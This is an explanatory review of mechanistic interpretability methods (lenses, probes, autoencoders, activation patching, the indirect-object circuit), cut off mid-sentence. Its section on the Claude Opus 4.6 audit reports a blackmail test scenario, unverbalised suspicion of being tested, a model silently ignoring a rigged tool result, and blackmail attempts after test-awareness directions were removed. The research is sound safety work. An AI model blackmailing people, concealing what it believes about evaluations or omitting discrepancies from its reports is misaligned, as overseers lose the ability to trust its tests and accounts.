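Philosophers and cognitive scientists asked similar questions about brains long before transformers. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) that researchers need to understand the nervous system at four nearly independent levels: the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms that implement the algorithm, and the hardware. His later, better-known list has three levels, called computational, algorithmic and implementational.

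The four-level version fits the Mary and John sentences well. The computation is to find the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues propose is to list the names, drop any that occurs twice and output the one left. Particular attention heads carry out these steps, and chips carry out the matrix multiplications. Researchers already know the multiplications exactly, but they lack an account of the algorithm and of which parts of the network perform it.

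An account at one of Marr's levels does not settle the others. A model that counted how often each name appears and chose the rarer one would give the same answers on these sentences by a different algorithm. Even an exact match on every possible input would not identify the mechanism. Giunti and Garavaglia describe two ways to organise attention that compute exactly the same function, one that masks later tokens and one that doesn't need a mask.

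In the most cited definition, from Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), a mechanism consists of entities and activities whose organisation lets them produce "regular changes" that lead from a starting condition to a finishing one. Other philosophers speak of parts and their interactions, or of parts, operations and organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, most of them aim to describe how scientists use the concept rather than to give strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

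By this standard, a list of 26 important heads is not yet an explanation, because it gives the entities without their activities or organisation. The definition also excludes some answers that pass the causal tests. For example, the final residual stream at the last position is a single vector that is both necessary and sufficient for the logits, but naming it leaves out every step between the prompt and that vector. Because the definition includes the word "regular", even an explanation of one prediction has to describe something that would work the same way under similar conditions.

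Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt these ideas to neural networks. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network and its output distribution. It excludes the program that samples a token, any tools the model can call, and explanations of a finished answer that rely on reading the chain of thought. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that this scope is limiting, because people use whole systems, and explaining each run of the network may not explain behaviour that emerges from many runs or from several interacting models.

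An ontic explanation refers to things that exist inside the model. Describing GPT-2 as looking up the rule "dogs bark" is ontic only if some activations or weights play that role, even if the description predicts the model's outputs. This condition is hard to check because researchers often describe a network using features they found with a second network, and those features may partly reflect the method that found them.

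A causal-mechanistic explanation gives an unbroken chain of steps from the input to the output. This rules out correlations, such as the finding that a neuron tends to be active when the model writes about dogs. It also rules out explanations that appeal to general laws or to purpose. "The model wrote this to be helpful" may summarise its behaviour well, but it doesn't identify any step in the computation.

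A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. The sum of direct contributions to a logit, described earlier, fails this condition as evidence for a circuit, because the terms have to add up whatever the mechanism is. Gao and Gao found that their sum matched the lead in Qwen3-4B with an average error of 0.045 nats, but for this reason they treat the match only as a check on their code.

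### The lookup-table counterexample

An explanation can do well on most of these tests and still be worthless. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* with a hypothetical way of splitting a network's weights into components. They want components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input.

Let $f(x\mid\theta)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. For each training input $x$, we can invent a separate component $\theta_x$ that produces the same output by itself, so that $f(x\mid\theta_x)=f(x\mid\theta)$, and declare that it matters only on $x$. These components probably won't add up to the original weights, so we add one more that makes up the difference and declare that it never matters.

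Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, so it doubles its input, and the data consist of the inputs 1, 3 and 5. The scheme gives each input its own component of size 2, plus a remainder of −4. These add up to the original weight: 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2. On each input, only one component is active, that component is necessary and sufficient, and the output is exactly right.

But the components amount to a lookup table of the data. They can be constructed from the network's outputs alone, and none of them applies to a new input such as 7. They also hide the only important fact about this network, that it treats all its inputs the same way. Testing one prompt at a time can't reveal the problem, because the explanation for each prompt is as short and accurate as possible.

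Bushnaq and colleagues exclude such cases with a stricter requirement. The output must stay the same when all the supposedly irrelevant components are absent, and also when any combination of them is fully or partly present. In the example, putting back the component for input 1 while the network processes input 3 raises the total weight to 4 and the output from 6 to 12. The lookup table therefore fails the requirement, while a single component of size 2 meets it.

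The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations of different prompts. If the components in $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$ and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$, then the two sets together should still work on both inputs:

$$f(x_1\mid\theta_{S_1})\approx f(x_1\mid\theta_{S_1\cup S_2}),\qquad f(x_2\mid\theta_{S_2})\approx f(x_2\mid\theta_{S_1\cup S_2}),$$

where $\theta_S$ is the sum of the components in $S$. Without this property, a thousand explanations of single prompts might be a thousand entries in a table. With it, they can in principle merge into an account of how the network handles a whole class of prompts.

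How strictly to apply the requirement is less clear. Components that do almost nothing on an input can still interact slightly, and someone who searches enough combinations may find one in which these effects add up to a different output. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical case in which demanding complete robustness would reject a decomposition that seems intuitively right. They suggest requiring robustness only to the combinations researchers are likely to use in practice, but say they have no fully satisfying answer.

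They are also unsure what a short explanation should describe. Their method looks for a brief description of the weights that matter on each input, but the goal is to understand the computation, and a few simple weights can interact in complicated ways through the network's nonlinear functions. Nobody has a general measure of how simple a component's role in the computation is.

### Why training produced these weights

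A perfect account of how the weights turn a prompt into a prediction would not explain why the network has those weights. Training affects a prediction only through the weights it produces, so two networks with the same architecture and identical weights would process every prompt identically, even if their developers had trained them on different data.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, answer part of the second question with a formula. They analysed a simplified transformer that has attention layers but no MLPs and whose weights start close to zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the prediction error. Early in training, one term dominates these steps, and it depends only on statistics of the training text. After $s$ steps of size $\eta$, the entry of the output matrix that connects token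 $i$ to token $j$ is approximately

$$s\,\eta\,P(i)\left(P(j\mid i)-\frac{1}{V}\right),$$

where $P(i)$ is how often token $i$ occurs, $P(j\mid i)$ is how often $j$ comes directly after it, and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The weight from "red" to "truck" therefore grows if "truck" follows "red" more often than it would if all words were equally likely. The formulas for the attention layers also include which words tend to occur earlier in the same text, and this connects "fish" to "pond" even when the two are never adjacent.

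Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They compared predicted and actual weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers are proportional. With small training steps, the similarity stayed above 0.998 throughout. With steps ten times larger, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100.

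This is an unusually direct link from training data to individual weights, but the model had not learned much by then. Its loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing evenly among all 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 210. In Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, patterns derived from the formulas matched the model closely at first. The match weakened as training continued, starting in the earlier layers. The formulas explain where a model's word associations begin, but they explain much less about the mechanisms a fully trained model uses.

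Another way to study the effect of training is to change the data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training samples most influenced particular attention heads in Pythia models, then removed those samples or added more like them. Changing a small fraction of the data this way significantly altered how the heads developed, while changing random samples had no effect. Repetitive, structured text such as LaTeX and XML was especially influential. When the researchers targeted induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt also changed.

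## What can be read from the activations?

To explain a particular prediction, researchers have to identify what the network represents at each stage between the prompt and the output. Wang and colleagues' account of the Mary and John sentences, for example, requires some activation in the middle of GPT-2 small to mark "John" as a repeated name. Researchers can translate activations into something a person can read with several tools, which differ in how many concepts they can report and in how they go wrong.

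### Linear probes

The simplest is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from prompts whose correct labels they already know. It computes

$$p=\operatorname{sigmoid}(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at one layer and position, training sets $w$ and $b$, and the sigmoid converts any number into a probability. If the probe labels new prompts correctly, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

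The model's answer may still not reflect that information. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a probe only on questions where the prompt agreed with common sense, then applied it unchanged to 80 questions where it didn't. In each of eight models, the probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time. The models' answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

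The probe may have learned to solve the problem itself. An activation carries a lot of information about the prompt's wording, and a classifier could combine that information into an answer that the model never computed. Ding and Zhang therefore trained the same kind of probe on shuffled labels, a standard control, and it scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower. This makes it unlikely that the probe could fit arbitrary labels, but it is weaker evidence against the possibility that the probe computes the answer from information about the wording.

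To test whether the model used what the probe could read, the researchers removed a direction from the activations in a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B. This was the direction along which a question differs from its reversed version ("does A cause B?" against "does B cause A?"). On commonsense questions, removing it erased 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two versions, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. On questions that contradict common sense, pushing the activation along the same direction barely changed the model's accuracy, but copying in the whole activation from a matched commonsense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers. The direction was therefore part of the computation, but it did not control the answer by itself.

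### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A probe can find only the concept that researchers trained it to find. The logit lens instead reports which tokens an activation points towards, out of the whole vocabulary. It treats the residual stream $h_\ell$ at an intermediate layer $\ell$ as if it were the final one, and applies the last normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

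The logit lens needs no training and works fairly well in late layers, because the remaining layers do little to change what a direction means. In earlier layers, the network may represent the same concept along a different direction, and the output is often noise. In Ding and Zhang's tests, the logit lens was right only 50% to 58% of the time on activations from which their probe could recover nearly every answer.

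The tuned lens is meant to fix this by training a linear map for each layer to match the model's eventual prediction. This training makes it good at predicting the output but bad at revealing the steps before it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared the lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens showed Mars and then red in the later layers, but before layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah".

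Gurnee and colleagues' own tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a change in an activation would affect what the model says. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If raising the fifth entry of the stream at layer 40 by 0.01 raises the ninth entry of the final stream by 0.02, the Jacobian has a 2 in row nine, column five. For each layer, they average these tables over 1,000 samples of text, over every position $t$ in a sample, and over the current and all later positions $t'$:

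$$J_\ell=\operatorname*{average}_{\text{samples},\ t\le t'}\ \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}.$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $L$ is the final layer.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix before unembedding it:

$$\operatorname{lens}(h_\ell)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

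Averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt depends on how the model uses a concept in that prompt. The average keeps only an activation's general tendency to make the model say a certain word, now or later. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, explains the benefit of including later positions with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", where the word is unlikely to come next but likely to come later.

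For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Claude Opus 4.5 answers correctly, 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the J-lens list in that order through the layers. Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the J-lens recovered that step more reliably than the other two lenses, though its advantage over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets.

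The lens still misses a lot. In roughly the first third of the network its readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the concepts are absent there or the lens fails to detect them. Some readings in later layers also make no sense to them. The lens can show only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to connect.

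In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a refinement called the J++ lens. Some positions in the text have very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. The J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also borrows a modified gradient from another variant, the R-lens. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses, this gradient treats some nonlinear factors, including the divisor in the normalisation, as constants. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but their note is preliminary and they compare it to a lab-meeting talk.

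### The claim of a shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that the J-lens reads something in language models that functions like the shared workspace in global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that many of them can read. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

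The J-lens assigns one direction in the residual stream to each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all sums of a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, a measure of how much activations differ from one another. If the J-space is a workspace, it should still have a large influence on tasks that require reasoning.

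The main evidence comes from swapping concepts. Exchanging the "spider" component of the activations for an "ant" component, with the rest left alone, changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 factual questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. One component can also affect answers to several different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent the model gave. In a wider test of this kind, however, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength.

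The researchers tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They averaged activations, without using the lens, to find a vector for each unstated middle step, then split each vector into a J-space part, typically 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space components at their original values, so most of its effect had also passed through the J-space.

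In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the "spider" direction doesn't simply contain a bit of "8", because then both swaps should start to work at the same depth. When the reviewer tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs that are too closely related, such as France and Paris. The experiments with other languages replicated, but those with poetry and arithmetic did not, perhaps because the reviewer made errors or the model was weaker.

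The workspace account also predicts that routine processing can bypass the J-space, so a reading can mislead by showing a concept that doesn't affect the model's output. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whatever they asked the model to do. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when they asked which language the passage was in, and changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish despite the swap.

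The model can also use a concept that doesn't appear in the readings. When it continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length. But no numbers appeared in the readings, and swapping lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

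Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". The reviewer is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but has no strong opinion on the comparison with brains. That comparison is clearly limited, because a single forward pass has none of the recurrent loops that the theory assigns to the brain. The working memory is the important part for explaining a prediction, and it doesn't depend on the comparison.

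### Descriptions in plain English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool that writes whole paragraphs about an activation. These can express ideas that a list of single words can't, such as "the user seems to be a Russian speaker writing in English". The tool consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

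The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. In place of one token's embedding, the researchers insert the activation, and the verbaliser then writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. It has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a learned linear map that turns its result into a vector. The verbaliser's reward is higher the closer this reconstruction $R(z)$ comes to the original:

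$$r=-\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2.$$

The researchers train the verbaliser with reinforcement learning to write descriptions that earn a higher reward, and they train the reconstructor with ordinary gradient descent to reduce its error. They report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. Their finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

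This reward doesn't require descriptions to be true or readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries and was told to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. A penalty also discouraged the verbaliser from changing too much during reinforcement learning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the descriptions do seem to convey information through their ordinary meaning. But the summaries also taught the verbaliser another model's guesses about what matters, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

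They evaluated the descriptions in five settings where they knew in advance what information an activation should contain. The descriptions recovered more of that information as training went on, although the gain was sometimes small. On one classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

The descriptions also contained false claims at what the researchers call a "substantial rate", which stayed about the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions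 of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used to tell whether a particular claim was true.

These checks cover only claims about the input text. They can't test a claim that the model suspects a trick, for example. The verbaliser might also add its own inferences or facts stored in its own weights. One experiment used a model trained on documents about an invented Oxford study and on exploiting the flaws that the study described. The verbaliser started as a copy of this model, and some of its descriptions named the study, although its later training data never mentioned it. This helps an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but the name could have come from the verbaliser's own weights rather than from the activation.

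Activation oracles are similar tools that answer a researcher's specific question about an activation, but the question can prompt a plausible guess. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, simple rewordings of the question raised or lowered the oracles' scores by up to 10%. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle's output was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

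Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to investigate Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered entirely English prompts in another language. In one case, the reply was in Russian, and the autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model had already taken the user for a Russian speaker before it reached the word "vodka". It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired English translations of foreign prompts with untranslated replies. This is good evidence for the tool because the descriptions led to a discovery that the researchers could confirm without them.

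The audit also found signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested when it didn't say so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

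Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed when it should. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if the description of any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. The measure rose when they pushed the activations towards test awareness and fell when they pushed them away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences could have been noise.

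The measure also missed cases. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the measure flagged. The 50 tokens often didn't include the place where the model wrote this, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to it didn't mention the suspicion. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test.

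Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such a suspicion affects behaviour by running the same scenario with Sonnet 4.5 and removing the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from its activations. The share of responses in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The reviewer suggests that part of this effect may arise simply because removing those directions stops the model from writing the words, so that it continues from a text that doesn't include "this is a test".

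### From a readable state to a computation

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* distinguishes methods that find a network's variables from those that find its algorithms, and places the J-lens in the first group. In the spider example, the lens and the swap show that the network represents the concept of a spider and uses that representation to arrive at 8. They don't show which attention heads carried information from "spins webs" to the end of the prompt, or which neurons used the spider representation to produce the number. A reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't even show how the model relates the three. Gurnee and colleagues also say they have not identified what causes a concept to enter the workspace.

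Plain-English descriptions can state such relations, but researchers can't tell which part of the activation led to which sentence. A high reconstruction score doesn't solve this. In the swapping experiments, 10% to 15% of a vector's variance accounted for most of its effect on the answer, so a description that captures 70% of the variance could still omit the part that determined the next token.

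Sometimes a reading hints at a procedure. In Qwen 3.6 27B, which has many Chinese phrases in its vocabulary, the reviewer and two collaborators found tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the readings of ambiguous sentences. When they pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model more often failed to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. This preliminary result indicates that the model was resolving an ambiguity, but not how it did so.

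A case from the Opus 4.6 audit required both kinds of method. The researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions suggesting that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then gone back to that result. To test this, they built an attribution graph. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still processing the problem. At the final answer, attention drew on both numbers, but more strongly on the model's own result.

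## How can one show that an internal component caused the output?

Researchers test whether a component caused the output with an intervention, which means changing something inside the network and seeing how the output responds. Reading an activation can't show that it caused anything, because it can contain information that no later part of the network uses.

The reasoning follows a counterfactual theory of causation, in which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Historians can't rerun a war with one general missing, but anyone who has a model's weights can run the same prompt again with a single activation altered. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, organise the field around this comparison. Suppose a component $z$ has the value $z_1$ on prompt $x$, and $m$ measures the output, for example as the lead of one token over another.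 The component's indirect effect is then

$$m(x\mid z=z_1)-m(x\mid \operatorname{do}(z=z_2)),$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets $z$ to $z_2$ and lets the rest of the network respond. The formula doesn't specify $z_2$, and the choice matters a great deal.

### Ablation

In an ablation, $z_2$ is a value meant to carry no information about the task. Suppose an attention head writes 6 along some direction when the repeated name comes first in a sentence, and 4 when it comes second. Zero ablation replaces both values with 0, which removes the distinction but also removes the average of 5, which later layers may rely on. Mean ablation replaces both values with that average. Resample ablation replaces the value with one from another prompt, so a 6 might become a 4.

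*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. In their study of the Mary and John sentences, Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead. They averaged activations over sentences with unrelated names, which preserved the information that a name should come next but not which name. This is one reason their circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between the names but not why it predicts a name at all.

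### Activation patching

Resample ablation with a carefully matched prompt is usually called activation patching. Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt is the same except that Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". With invented numbers, the experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations. "Mary" leads "John" by 3.0 logits.
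2. Run the corrupted prompt. The lead of "Mary" is now −1.0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with its saved clean value. The lead rises to 1.0.

The share of the effect that the head restores is

$$\frac{1.0-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)}=\frac{2}{4}=0.5.$$

The patch also changes the name to which the model gives the higher probability from "John" to "Mary", so a researcher who counted only changed answers would record a complete success.

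Patching also works in the other direction, by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. Suppose this lowers the lead only from 3.0 to 2.6, a tenth of the total difference. The two results are compatible because the head's output is enough to change the lead a lot, but when it is wrong, other heads mostly compensate. Restoring a clean activation tests sufficiency, and corrupting one tests necessity, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates.

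The result also depends on the pair of prompts. If the corrupted prompt changed the store to a park but kept the names the same, the same head might write the same vector on both prompts, and patching it would not change the output.

Patching one component at a time can miss interactions between components. In an idealised analysis, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) considers a class of cubic interactions between components with affine connections. Single patches miss 30% of the dimensions of this class when there are two components, and 71% when there are five. Detecting these dimensions requires patching components together.

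### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the component, so it doesn't show which connection mattered. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect of one head, the sender, on one receiver, such as the queries of a later head:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with different names, saving all activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the other sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLPs compute normally, and save the input that the receiver would now get.
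3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the saved value, and let everything after the receiver respond.

Because the other heads are frozen in step 2, the sender can influence the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs between them.

### Steering and gradient estimates

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen vector to the activation, $h' = h+\alpha v$, and doesn't require a second prompt. A large enough $\alpha$ can often change the output. Such a change shows that the network responds to the direction $v$, but not that it normally uses $v$, because the added vector may be far larger than anything that occurs naturally.

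Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put patching, steering and ablation on a single scale. A dose of +1 is the component's value on the actual prompt, −1 is its value on a contrasting prompt, and 0 is the midpoint. A full patch is at −1, and strong steering can go well beyond −1. The doses for zero and mean ablation depend on the data and can differ from prompt to prompt.

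All these methods need a new run of the model for each component they test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each head at each position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each activation:

$$\text{effect of patching } a\;\approx\;(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\nabla_a m.$$

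If an activation differs by 4 between the two runs and the gradient is 0.5, the estimate is 2 logits. The estimate assumes the output changes linearly with the activation, so it can be badly wrong where attention or an MLP responds nonlinearly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the estimate to find promising candidates, which researchers should then check with exact patching.

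### The indirect-object circuit

The classic use of these methods is still Wang and colleagues' study of the Mary and John sentences, which worked backwards from the logits. They used path patching from each head directly to the output and found three late heads that push the output strongly towards "Mary". On average, 59% of these heads' attention goes to the correct name. To test whether the heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers multiplied the activations at a name by each head's output-value matrix. The name was then among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

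The researchers next looked for whatever makes these heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John", and path patching into their queries identified four earlier heads. Further steps back led to heads that detect the repetition. The complete circuit has seven types of head:

| Type | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal a repetition |
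| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the repetition by this other route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
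| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are disabled |

The S-inhibition heads could be signalling which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with different names, a different order of names, or both. The resulting lead was close to

$$2.31\,P+0.99\,N,$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. $N$ works the same way for the name signal, and is 0 if the signal is for an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured lead was −3.16. With only the position reversed, it gives −1.32, against a measured −0.99. So the model mostly avoids the place where "John" first appeared, and the name itself matters less than half as much. The simple description "drop any name that occurs twice" doesn't reveal this.

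The circuit fails the hardest completeness tests and covers only the attention heads. Disabling any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but disabling all the MLPs after the first left the model unable to do the task. The study doesn't explain what those MLPs contribute or why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, some of the heads that directly affected the answer didn't attend to either name, so the explanation may not carry over even to that model.

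Later work shows that the size of the circuit depends on the test researchers choose, which makes the number 26 look less fundamental. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports that, by the score it uses, the smallest set of heads that passes a threshold of 0.9 on this task has three heads in GPT-2 small and two in five other models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds. This doesn't refute the larger circuit, because a small set can pass one test while omitting heads that also affect the prediction.

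### Testing a hypothesised algorithm

A list of important heads doesn't establish which algorithm they carry out. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network at a high level. Researchers write the algorithm as a causal model with named variables and propose which activations correspond to each variable. The description is correct if changing a variable and changing the corresponding activations always have matching effects. The main test is the interchange intervention, which uses activation patching and checks the result against the algorithm's prediction.

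Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it first computes $S=a+b$ and then adds $c$. Take 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 4, 5, 6 as the source input. On the source input, $S$ is 9. If we replace $S$ with 9 while the algorithm processes the base input, it should output 9 + 3 = 12.

We then copy the activation that supposedly holds $S$ from the source run into the base run. If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis passes. The output will instead be 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 if the activation holds only $b$, or 15 if it already holds the complete sum. All three networks add correctly on ordinary inputs, so we can distinguish them only by intervening.

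Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. According to *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), a score of 100% makes the algorithm a faithful explanation for the interventions the researchers performed. The score doesn't cover other interventions. The mapping from the algorithm's variables to the network's activations also has to be restricted, because almost any algorithm can be made to fit if arbitrary mappings are allowed.

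A variable may be spread across many neurons, so copying individual neurons can miss it. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction, or a few directions, that behave like the variable when patched. For a unit vector $v$, the patch changes the base activation only along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h_{\text{base}}+\big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}}-v\cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)v.$$

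Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used this method to look for the position signal in GPT-2 small. They patched between sentences that differed only in whether Mary or John came first. Patching a single direction in the residual stream between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers made the model predict the wrong name 74.8% of the time. This is expected if the direction carries the signal, so it supports Wang and colleagues' account. But patching the entire residual stream at the same place made the model predict the wrong name only 54.8% of the time, which is odd because the entire stream includes that direction.

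### Components that compensate

When researchers disable one component, others sometimes compensate, an effect called self-repair. The backup heads do this for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, one negative name mover also began to support the correct name. They guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages robustness.

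Ahmad and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which no component has to switch on in an emergency. They build on work by McDougall and colleagues, who found a head in GPT-2 small that pushes down the model's leading candidate for the next token. When the prediction weakens, such a head has less to suppress, and this looks like a repair. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the contribution of a later component $r$ to the answer follows a straight line,

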